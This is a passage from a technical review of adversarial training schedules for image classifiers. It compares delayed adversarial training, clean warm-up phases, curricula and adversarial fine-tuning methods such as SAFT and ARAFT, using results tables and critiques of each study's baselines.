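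Gupta and colleagues chose this rule because the clean loss flattened at roughly the epoch when the saved attacks began to work on the finished network. The two curves come from separate runs, one clean and one adversarial, so the match may be a coincidence. The rule still requires tuning, since Gupta and colleagues set W and D by experiment.

### A run of 155 epochs

For the WideResNet, an epoch takes about 0.9 minutes with clean examples and 5.7 minutes with adversarial ones. The total training time of 7.8 hours therefore implies a switch at about epoch 85, which gives this schedule:

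| Epochs | Examples | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–85 | Clean | 0.1 |
| 86–100 | Adversarial | 0.1 |
| 101–105 | Adversarial | 0.01 |
| 106–150 | Adversarial | 0.001 |
| 151–155 | Adversarial | 0.0001 |

During the clean phase, robust accuracy stays near zero. When training switches to adversarial examples, the training loss rises sharply, then gradually falls as the network adapts. Robust accuracy rises much faster than in a network trained adversarially from the start, and it jumps again when the learning rate drops after epoch 100.

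Gupta and colleagues tried switching at epochs 55, 65, 75, 85, 102 and 120. The four switches before the first drop in the learning rate gave better results than ordinary adversarial training. The two later switches lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

Late switching fails because the learning rate is by then too small for the weights to change as much as they need to, given that a standard network has almost no robustness. The sum of the learning rates over the remaining epochs roughly measures how far the weights can still move. It is 1.60 after a switch at epoch 85, but only 0.08 at epoch 102 and 0.03 at epoch 120. Gupta and colleagues therefore rule out starting from a fully converged model, though their conclusion holds only if the learning rate never rises again.

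### Accuracy and training time

Each cell lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy and training time, in that order. The attack is 10-step PGD at 8/255, except on MNIST, where it is 40-step PGD at 0.3.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary adversarial training | Delayed Adversarial Training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10 | 86.8% / 48.5% / 14.7 h | 87.9% / 49.7% / 7.8 h |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 75.2% / 41.0% / 6.8 h | 74.4% / 41.1% / 3.7 h |
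| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.8% / 37.0% / 2.5 h | 72.8% / 40.4% / 1.6 h |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 44.2% / 15.2% / 6.9 h | 46.6% / 15.2% / 4.0 h |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 44.7% / 14.2% / 2.6 h | 46.7% / 14.2% / 1.4 h |
| MNIST, two-layer network | 98.2% / 91.4% / 2.2 h | 98.2% / 91.9% / 1.9 h |

The large time savings follow directly from the method, but its effect on clean accuracy is mixed. The WideResNet gains 1.1 points, while the two smaller networks lose 0.8 and 1.0 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, those smaller networks gain 2.4 and 2.0 points at equal robustness, which still holds to within 0.1 points under 100 steps of PGD.

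The delayed schedule also has less time for robust overfitting, so the runs with early stopping are a useful check on the CIFAR-10 results:

| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary, stopped early | Delayed, stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28x10 | 87.1% / 49.2% / 10.9 h | 87.9% / 53.6% / 4.1 h |
| ResNet-50 | 73.2% / 42.3% / 5.0 h | 72.2% / 41.6% / 1.8 h |
| ResNet-18 | 71.0% / 40.6% / 1.9 h | 69.9% / 41.1% / 0.9 h |

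With early stopping, the delayed ResNet-18's lead in robust accuracy shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.5, so most of the original lead probably came from less overfitting. For the WideResNet, the lead grows from 1.2 points to 4.4. But the stopping rule ends training when the clean loss on test images levels off after the first drop in the learning rate, not when robust accuracy is highest. For the WideResNet, that was at about epoch 115. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy peaks shortly after the first drop, so the ordinary run may have been past its peak when it stopped. The rule also uses the test images to decide when to stop, which could slightly inflate the results.

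The two smaller networks are also weak baselines. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-18 is 8.7 points less accurate than the one that Pang and colleagues trained with PGD. Gupta and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so gradient masking could have inflated some of the robust accuracies.

Their results do not seem to depend on a particular random seed or training schedule. The WideResNet performed similarly with several seeds. When they roughly halved the number of epochs and lowered the learning rate earlier, the delayed version took 6.8 hours instead of 9.5 and was almost two points more robust.

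*Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (Gong, 2023) independently tested Delayed Adversarial Training on CIFAR-10 with a stronger ResNet-50. Over 200 epochs, ordinary adversarial training took 563 minutes and reached 86.60% clean and 46.26% robust accuracy. Delayed Adversarial Training took 307 minutes and reached 86.82% and 43.08%. With early stopping, the delayed network was 0.2 points less accurate on clean images and 1.4 points less robust. The test therefore confirms the time savings but shows no real gain in clean accuracy. However, Gong switched to adversarial examples after epoch 100, although the learning rate had already dropped at epoch 60, and Gupta and colleagues advise against switching after a drop.

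### The kernel explanation

*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why clean examples can replace adversarial ones in the early epochs. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. It is the dot product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights.

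For a linear score w·x, those gradients are just the inputs. With inputs (2, 1) and (1, −1), the kernel is 5 between the first input and itself, and 1 between the two inputs. A step that raises the first score by 0.5 therefore raises the second by 0.1. These kernel values stay fixed in a linear model but can change as a deep network trains, and when they do, the network is learning new features.

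Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs and computed the kernel on 500 images after every epoch. To compare two kernels, they used one minus their cosine similarity, which is zero when the kernels are equal up to scale. The kernel for clean images went through three stages:

- In about the first ten epochs, it changed quickly.
- From then until the first drop in the learning rate, at epoch 100, it hardly changed.
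- After the drop, it changed sharply again.

Standard and adversarial training produced similar kernels in the early epochs, and large differences appeared only after epoch 100. Li and colleagues infer that the choice of training method matters mostly in the last stage. The evidence is less clear for attacked images, whose kernels developed differently under the two methods. Li and colleagues leave open why the three stages occur.

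*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) is partly consistent with this picture. It tracks sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rises steadily in the first stage of both adversarial and standard training, but the two diverge later. The experiments do not include switching from one kind of training to the other.

Li and colleagues tested switching with TE, an adversarial training method that prevents robust overfitting by also training the network towards the average of its own past predictions. A clean epoch took 25 seconds and an adversarial epoch took 90. The second column below gives the sum of the learning rates over the remaining epochs, calculated from their schedule.

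| Switch after epoch | Learning rates left | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clean phase | 10.55 | 18,000 s | 81.93% | 50.50% |
| 90 | 1.55 | 12,150 s | 81.20% | 49.44% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 11,500 s | 81.23% | 49.02% |
| 110 | 0.45 | 10,850 s | 81.67% | 49.11% |
| 140 | 0.15 | 8,900 s | 81.43% | 47.20% |
| 150 | 0.05 | 8,250 s | 77.27% | 43.60% |
| 160 | 0.04 | 7,600 s | 78.27% | 43.22% |

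Switching at epoch 100 cuts training time by 36% and lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. Switching at epoch 140 cuts training time by 51% but lowers robust accuracy by 3.3 points. No switching epoch improves either accuracy. TE already prevents robust overfitting, so a shorter adversarial phase cannot help by reducing it. This may be why switching doesn't produce the gains here that Gupta and colleagues saw.

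Li and colleagues recommend switching between epochs 110 and 140, after the first drop in the learning rate, while Gupta and colleagues recommend switching before that drop. The difference probably comes from the learning rate schedules. Li and colleagues keep the rate at 0.01 for 50 epochs after the first drop, whereas the WideResNet schedule keeps it there for only five. In both studies, results are poor when the learning rates for the epochs after the switch add up to less than about 0.1.

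### TAET: data with rare classes

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, applied a two-phase schedule to long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many images and others have few. Their main dataset is a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has ten times as many images as its smallest. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

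TAET trains a ResNet-18 on clean images for 40 epochs, then on adversarial images for 60. The loss in the second phase combines the average of the class losses, a penalty for classes whose loss is far from that average, and a term that gives extra weight to the classes with the highest losses. TAET's balanced accuracy was 74.67% on clean images and 30.57% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.00% and 24.28% for PGD training.

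Much of that lead may come from the new loss. To isolate the effect of the clean phase, Wang and colleagues compared TAET with a version that uses the same loss from the first epoch onward. The 40 clean epochs raised clean accuracy by 7.19 points and balanced accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.04 points.

The gain in clean accuracy is the largest in any of these studies, and it makes sense that a network with few examples of some classes would benefit from learning them in an easier form first. The gain in robustness is less certain. Wang and colleagues tested every network after its final epoch, so the gain could come from less overfitting. Two of their tables also appear to list the same TAET network, with 76.31% ordinary clean accuracy in both, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 39.24% in one and 37.10% in the other, a difference twice as large as the gain in robustness.

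They estimate that the clean phase reduces computation by 39%, but they adjust twice for clean epochs requiring less computation. By their figures, a clean epoch takes about 14% as much computation as an adversarial one, so replacing 40 of 100 adversarial epochs with clean ones saves about 34%.

### AET: 20 clean epochs on balanced data

The same group then tested the schedule on ordinary datasets in *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which calls it Adversarial Evolution Training (AET). The main version uses 20 clean epochs followed by 80 adversarial ones. On a ResNet-50, a clean epoch took 19 seconds and an adversarial epoch took 124, so the schedule saved 17% of the training time.

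They combined the clean phase with four adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. ADT trains on a learned distribution of perturbations for each image, and MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Method | 100 adversarial epochs | 20 clean, 80 adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 70.16% / 36.23% | 72.97% / 36.21% |
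| TRADES | 72.07% / 19.61% | 77.85% / 21.91% |
| ADT | 69.55% / 34.76% | 72.31% / 35.38% |
| MART | 68.92% / 32.27% | 69.22% / 33.74% |

Clean accuracy generally rose, and robust accuracy generally rose or stayed level. On CIFAR-100 with PGD training, however, clean accuracy rose from 44.07% to 45.85% while robust accuracy fell slightly, from 16.63% to 16.23%. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely changed and robust accuracy fell by 2.25 percentage points.

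After the switch, the networks became robust within about five epochs, a period Wang and colleagues call the "Magic Phase". A small vision transformer took about ten, even though it started from pretrained weights and so already had useful features. Clean accuracy can fall just as quickly. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), two networks that identify where a photograph was taken lost 9.5 and 6.9 points of clean accuracy in their first three epochs of plain adversarial training.

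The length of the clean phase matters:

| Clean epochs out of 100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.50% | 40.13% |
| 10 | 68.41% | 40.42% |
| 20 | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30 | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40 | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50 | 64.02% | 36.80% |
| 60 | 62.10% | 35.06% |

Between 10 and 30 clean epochs help a little, while 50 lower clean accuracy by 3.5 points and robust accuracy by 3.3. The learning rate may again explain why 50 clean epochs lower even clean accuracy. AET reduces it smoothly from the first epoch to the last. At epoch 20, 61% of the schedule's total learning rate remains, but at epoch 50 only 18% does, so a network that switches then can adapt only a little afterward. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that the best length depends on the dataset, since 40 clean epochs worked best on the long-tailed data.

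### The distribution-shift argument

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why AET should work. The attacked images change from round to round because the network they target changes. Let D_t be the distribution of training inputs in round t, h_t the network in that round, and R̂_t(h_t) its average loss on the n training examples. They bound the adversarial risk of the final network, meaning its expected loss under attack, as follows:

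R_adv(h_T) ≤ (1/T) Σ R̂_t(h_t) + (L/T) Σ W₁(D_t, D_{t+1}) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n))

L limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes, and the bound is meant to hold with probability 1 − δ. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the examples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The middle term therefore measures how much the training data drift. Wang and colleagues argue that a clean phase reduces this drift in the inputs to the network's last layer.

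| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| The attacks on the final network resemble those in the last round | Assumed |
| The final network's risk is at most the average risk over all rounds | Asserted without proof |
| A shift from D_t to D_{t+1} changes the risk by at most L · W₁ | Proved, if the loss changes no faster than L allows |
| Clean training brings the features of clean and attacked images closer together | Assumed |
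| Networks with a clean phase become robust quickly and have higher clean accuracy | Measured |

Bounding the final risk by the average risk can fail for the two-phase schedule that the argument is meant to explain. For example, if the clean epochs count as rounds, and the loss is 0.4 in each of 20 clean rounds and 1.2 in each of 80 adversarial rounds, the average is 1.04, which is below the final loss of 1.2. The bound can also fail because of robust overfitting, in which the risk on new images rises late in training.

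The last term of the bound is also too simple, because the bound leaves out the standard term for how easily the model can memorise its training data.

There is also no direct evidence that clean training brings the features closer together. In the original pixels, the drift is small under any schedule, since two attacked versions of an image differ by at most 16/255 in any colour value. The argument therefore depends on the distances between features, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. The network's behaviour at the switch suggests the opposite. After training only on clean images, it has almost no robust accuracy, so small changes to the pixels must move its features far enough to change nearly every answer.

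A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on a bound, is that the network already has features that separate the classes after the clean phase, and adversarial training only has to adjust them. Wang and colleagues also suggest this. It fits the rapid rise in robustness but does not explain why clean accuracy is still higher 80 epochs later.

### How reliable AET's results are

Clean accuracy varies more among the PGD baselines than between any baseline and AET. Four tables report PGD training on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with clean accuracies of 67.50%, 69.63%, 70.16% and 71.03%. AET leads these baselines by 0.91, 1.70, 2.81 and 1.38 points, respectively.

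The tables omit the architecture used, although the experiments included ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50-2 and a vision transformer. If the architectures differ between tables, that could explain the spread, and the comparisons within each table would still be fair. If they are the same, random variation between runs is about as large as the effect. The tables also omit the number of seeds and error bars, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right. AET has the higher clean accuracy in all four comparisons, which is some evidence of a real gain, probably of one to three points in this set-up.

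Wang and colleagues' set-up is weak. PGD training reaches about 70% clean accuracy and 36% under AutoAttack, both about 12 points below Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues took their ResNets from a standard software library and changed only the last layer. These networks are designed for photographs of about 224 by 224 pixels, and their first layers shrink a CIFAR image from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8 before most of the processing. This loss of detail probably explains much of the gap. The benefit of a clean phase might be larger or smaller in a network built for small images.

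The TRADES baseline is further from the usual results. Its robust accuracy of 19.61% is 30 points below that of Pang and colleagues' TRADES network and 17 points below PGD training in the same table, although TRADES and PGD training normally perform about equally well. In *TAET*, the same group's TRADES network reached 31.83% under AutoAttack, despite training on a smaller, long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. A low weight on the robustness term could reduce robust accuracy, but it should also raise clean accuracy, which is only 72.07%. Something in the implementation or the settings was probably wrong, so the gain of 5.8 points with AET is little evidence of how AET would affect TRADES when it works properly.

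As with TAET, the main comparison uses the final checkpoints. A convincing test would use a network designed for small images, several seeds, and the most robust checkpoint from each run. Nobody seems to have published such a test of AET.

### Raising the attack strength gradually

A two-phase schedule switches from no attack to a full-strength one all at once. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Liu and Song (2018) instead increase the attack's strength gradually, measuring it by the number of PGD steps. The network first trains against a weak attack. Each time it learns to classify most of the attacked images correctly, the number of steps increases, up to a preset limit. They argue that training against a strong attack from the start makes a network overfit to that attack.

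The early epochs of a curriculum need less computation than full PGD training, but more than clean training, because every batch still needs an attack. Someone also has to decide when to raise the strength. Wang and colleagues' version of the curriculum measures robust accuracy on validation images after every epoch and goes back to an earlier checkpoint if there is no improvement, which adds to the training time. They compared it with AET on CIFAR-10:

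| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 71.03% | 35.70% |
| AET | 72.41% | 36.57% |
| Curriculum | 73.02% | 34.61% |

The curriculum has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. The differences are again small compared with the spread between AET's baselines, so the ranking is uncertain.

Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), stops each attack soon after the network misclassifies the example. Early in training, this may take only one or two steps. As the network becomes more robust, attacks need more steps to succeed, so the examples become harder without anyone having to decide when to strengthen the attack. The paper reports better results than Cai and colleagues' curriculum and ordinary PGD training.

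In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), the model trains on clean examples for the first epochs, and then the perturbation budget rises gradually from zero to its full value. Compared with a fixed budget, this schedule consistently gives higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy.

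## Adversarially fine-tuning a fully trained model

A two-phase schedule can also begin with a complete standard training run, after which the model trains briefly on adversarial examples. This is called adversarial fine-tuning. Researchers can use it on models that someone else trained, including ones they could not afford to train themselves. However, Gupta and colleagues had ruled out starting from a fully converged model.

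### Ten adversarial epochs

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on clean images for 200 epochs and then on PGD examples for only ten. In those ten epochs, Jeddi and colleagues raised the learning rate steadily from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and then halved it every epoch:

| Adversarial epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
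| Learning rate (× 0.0001) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The learning rate starts low, which is meant to prevent forgetting. Attacked images differ from the clean ones the network was trained on, and large early updates could overwrite what it has learned. The rate then rises so that the network adapts faster. Finally, it decays quickly, which leaves little time for robust overfitting. Jeddi and colleagues attribute this overfitting partly to long stretches at one learning rate.

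They tested the decay by fine-tuning the same pretrained PreActResNet-18 with six schedules, which halved the learning rate every 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 epochs. Slower decay raised robust accuracy on training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on test images. They did not test the slow start separately, so there is less evidence that it matters.

### Why a converged model can still adapt

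Gupta and colleagues' late switches failed because the learning rate had already dropped and stayed low. Jeddi and colleagues instead raise it after the switch.

The ten rates in the table add up to only 0.002, whereas Gupta and colleagues' schedule still had 0.03 left at their latest switch, which failed. These totals seem to contradict this explanation, but they aren't directly comparable because the two groups used different optimisers. Gupta and colleagues trained the WideResNet with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned with Adam, which first divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. If a weight's gradient stays at 0.001, SGD with a rate of 0.001 moves the weight by 0.000001 per update, ignoring momentum. Adam with a rate of 0.0005 moves it by about 0.0005, 500 times as far.

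Adversarial fine-tuning of a fully trained model can also work with SGD if the learning rate is raised again. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, started from a vision transformer with 96.26% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned it adversarially for 40 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.04, so the per-epoch rates added up to about 1.4. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 41.16%. Gupta and colleagues also reset the learning rate when they switched to adversarial training in their MNIST experiment, which used Adam. The obstacle they found was therefore probably the low learning rate, not convergence itself.

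### Accuracy and training time

Jeddi and colleagues tested robustness with 20 steps of PGD, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR and 2/255 on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486 min |
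| CIFAR-100 | From scratch | WideResNet-28-10 | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 min |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned | WideResNet-28-10 | 68.15% | 23.29% | 486 min |
| ImageNet | From scratch | ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 h |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuned | ResNet-50 | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 h |

The CIFAR-10 comparison is the least reliable, because the networks differ and the baseline's accuracies are typical of an overfitted network. On CIFAR-100, the networks have the same architecture, and fine-tuning gains 6.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.8 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet, it gains 1.5 points of clean accuracy and loses 2 points of robust accuracy, which looks like a move along the trade-off curve. Jeddi and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so gradient masking could have inflated any of the robust accuracies.

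Adversarial fine-tuning still gives much lower clean accuracy than standard training, which reached 95.01% on CIFAR-10 (with the WideResNet-32-10), 82% on CIFAR-100 and 76.04% on ImageNet. When Jeddi and colleagues raised the attack budget for fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 network from 8/255 to 10/255, its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose by 1.8 points and its clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

The tenfold saving in time applies only if a trained model already exists. Standard training of the CIFAR-100 network took about 750 minutes, so both phases together took about a quarter as long as adversarial training from scratch.

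Fine-tuning compares less well with a stronger baseline. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (2020) adversarially fine-tuned a normally trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs at a low learning rate. The model's robust accuracy was slightly above Jeddi and colleagues' 51.7%, but about 5 points below the result of full training with the same adversarial method.

### What pretraining adds

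Better pretraining can improve both clean and robust accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with a ResNet-50 pretrained on around a billion images, most without reliable labels. After the same ten epochs of fine-tuning, it had 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy, 5 and 7.5 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50. The architecture and fine-tuning data were the same, so the gain must come from the starting weights. They do not report this network's clean accuracy before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning reduced it.

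On CIFAR-10, more pretraining data helped much less. Adding 500,000 images to the clean phase raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points to 88.42% and robust accuracy by 1.1 points to 52.8%. Carmon and colleagues' TRADES network, which had the same architecture but used such extra images in adversarial training, was about 10 points more robust. Extra images therefore seem to add far more robustness when the network also trains on attacked versions of them, but this takes much more computation.

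Pretraining can itself be adversarial. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on reduced-size ImageNet images, then adversarially fine-tuned it for five epochs. This improved robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 points on CIFAR-100. When they repeated the pretraining without the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was only 1.04 points lower. The network must therefore have learned robust features that are useful for natural images in general, not just for the CIFAR-10 classes.

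*Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combined adversarial pretraining with self-supervised tasks, which need no labels. This pretraining raised the final robustness and made fine-tuning faster, but adversarial fine-tuning contributed most to robustness.

### Fine-tuning for a new task

Jeddi and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned networks that had already learned the classes. But people often fine-tune a general image model for a new task, so it has to learn new classes and become robust at the same time. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé and colleagues tested this with six non-robust pretrained models and five small datasets, including ones of bird species, car models and aircraft variants.

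Training at the full budget from the first epoch sometimes failed completely. The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten attack steps at 4/255, for Swin, a vision transformer:

| Task | Full budget throughout | Gradually rising budget |
|---|---|---|
| Varied objects (Caltech-256) | 79.97% / 57.16% | 85.43% / 56.39% |
| Car models | 60.20% / 29.70% | 84.70% / 43.20% |
| Aircraft variants | 7.70% / 4.80% | 73.80% / 32.00% |

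With standard fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on the varied objects, epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Training lasted only 50 epochs, which left the network little time to learn the harder tasks. The gradual schedule avoids the delay by using clean images for the first 12 epochs and raising the attack budget to its full value by epoch 37.

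When training switched straight from clean images to the full budget here, accuracy fell back to its starting level and did not recover unless the clean phase was very short. Abrupt switches worked in Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, perhaps because the learning rate was still high and many adversarial epochs remained. Jeddi and colleagues also switch abruptly, but their low initial learning rate may have the same effect as starting with weak attacks, since both limit how much the network changes at first.

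The gradual schedule gave higher clean accuracy than the fixed budget in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. It also gave higher robust accuracy in 21 combinations at 4/255 and 27 at 8/255. The results were different for models that were already robust. On the aircraft dataset, for example, the gradual schedule gave a robustly pretrained Swin higher clean accuracy than the fixed budget (77.2% against 74.0%) but lower robust accuracy (49.9% against 56.5%).

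These results also show how much robust pretraining helps. On the aircraft, the ordinary Swin with its better schedule nearly matched the clean accuracy of the robust Swin with a fixed budget (73.8% and 74.0%), but its robust accuracy was 24.5 points lower.

### Weaker attacks to protect clean accuracy

Another way to preserve clean accuracy is to limit the attacks used in fine-tuning. In *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) asked how much robustness a network could gain without losing any clean accuracy, with uses such as medical diagnosis in mind. They fine-tuned normally trained networks for 60 epochs on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

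Their attack changes only the colour values with the largest gradients, and it limits the total size of the change rather than the largest change to any one value. Its strength falls steadily over the first 50 epochs, and the last ten epochs use only clean images. Ngnawé and colleagues instead increase the difficulty over time.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last row is ordinary adversarial training with a small budget, 2.55/255.

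| Training | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 5/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7% | 45.0% | 15.9% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the regulated attack | 93.8% | 64.9% | 31.0% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.8% | 66.1% | 30.9% | 11.0% |

In the reported results, fine-tuning gives almost the same robustness as the small-budget adversarial training, with 5 points more clean accuracy, but the attack used for testing looks weak. The standard network keeps 5.6% accuracy at 8/255, while Hou and colleagues report 0.0% for a standard CIFAR-10 network elsewhere in the same paper. Their test takes 20 steps, each one twentieth of the budget, so a colour value reaches the edge of the allowed range only if nearly every step moves it the same way. A stronger attack would lower all the robust accuracies and could change the comparison. Even on these results, the fine-tuned network has little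 robustness at the usual budget of 8/255.

### Changing only 5% of the weights

If fine-tuning loses clean accuracy because it overwrites what the network had learned, changing fewer weights might help. Wang, Ding and Wang tested this in October 2026 with sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT). They first trained adversarially for one epoch to measure the size of each weight's gradient on attacked images. They then trained only the 5% of weights with the largest average gradients, leaving the rest at their pretrained values.

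They chose this approach after finding that 5% of a vision transformer's weights received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial fine-tuning. When they set those weights to zero in the finished model, accuracy under PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%. Setting a random 5% to zero lowered it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the high-gradient weights also lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights matter for clean accuracy as well as robustness.

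They compared SAFT with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network and dataset | Before | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 96.26% / 0% | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.49% / 0% | 83.09% / 40.53% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
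| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.26% / 0% | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.29% / 29.85% | 67.37% / 33.20% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.10% / 0% | 64.14% / 22.58% | 60.78% / 19.76% | 62.60% / 21.80% |
| ViT-B, Tiny ImageNet | 80.94% / 0% | 58.82% / 14.92% | 55.53% / 4.89% | 54.40% / 14.34% |

SAFT is more robust than LoRA in every row, but it loses another 1.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy compared with training all the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that the frozen weights leave the network less freedom to fit clean images. With the TRADES loss and ViT-B on CIFAR-10, SAFT had slightly higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning (87.00% compared with 86.24%) and slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack (41.04% compared with 41.38%). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues accept that SAFT does not eliminate the trade-off.

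Accuracy depends heavily on which weights are trained. Training the 5% selected by SAFT gave 82.55% clean accuracy and 44.41% under PGD, while training a random 5% gave 52.32% and 11.92%. Choosing the weights with the largest gradients on clean images gave 54.33% clean accuracy and 25.36% under PGD. Training only 1% of the weights, selected as in SAFT, was nearly as good as training 5%, with 81.51% clean accuracy and 40.82% under AutoAttack.

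SAFT's practical benefit is lower memory use, which fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB for ViT-B. It does not save time, because each step still computes all the gradients. The fine-tuned transformers are not especially robust. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues trained a much smaller ResNet-18 from scratch with PGD. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as that of ViT-B with SAFT, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is nearly 7 points higher.

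### Keeping the outputs close to the original model's

Fine-tuning can penalise changes in the output instead of freezing weights. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara did this in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (November 2026) for networks that work out where a photograph was taken. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and looks for the closest descriptor in a database of photographs with known locations. They measured top-1 recall, the share of queries whose closest match shows the right place, instead of accuracy.

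They started from two published models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. An attack of just 1/255 reduced the recall of both to 0.2% or less. Their method, ARAFT, minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_clean + L_rank + ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

L_clean is the models' original training loss on clean images. L_rank is large when an attacked photograph x′ is closer to photographs of other places than to its hardest correct match, the one with the least similar descriptor. The last term, the anchor, compares the new model's descriptor of the attacked photograph, f(x′), with the frozen original model's descriptor of the clean one, f₀(x). Without an anchor, training can change the descriptors in any way that protects the attacked photographs, even if this lowers recall on clean ones.

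After one clean epoch, ARAFT also raises the attack budget gradually to 4/255 over the next five. The plain adversarial training baseline uses the same schedule and attack, but with no anchor and a simpler ranking loss.

Kira and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 5 points of clean recall on validation images. The table shows the best robust recall, averaged over attacks at 2/255 and 4/255, that each method reached for a given clean loss:

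| Model and method | Clean loss up to 5 points | Up to 10 points | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, plain adversarial training | 0 | 21.7 | 56.1 |
| SuperVLAD, ARAFT | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| BoQ, plain adversarial training | 0 | 28.7 | 58.3 |
| BoQ, ARAFT | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

ARAFT's most robust checkpoints lost 4.6 points of clean recall on SuperVLAD and 4.7 on BoQ. Every checkpoint from plain adversarial training lost more than 5 points, so the only way to stay within that limit was to keep the original model, which has no robustness. Plain adversarial training eventually produced more robust models than ARAFT, but only after losing 14.3 points of clean recall on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ.

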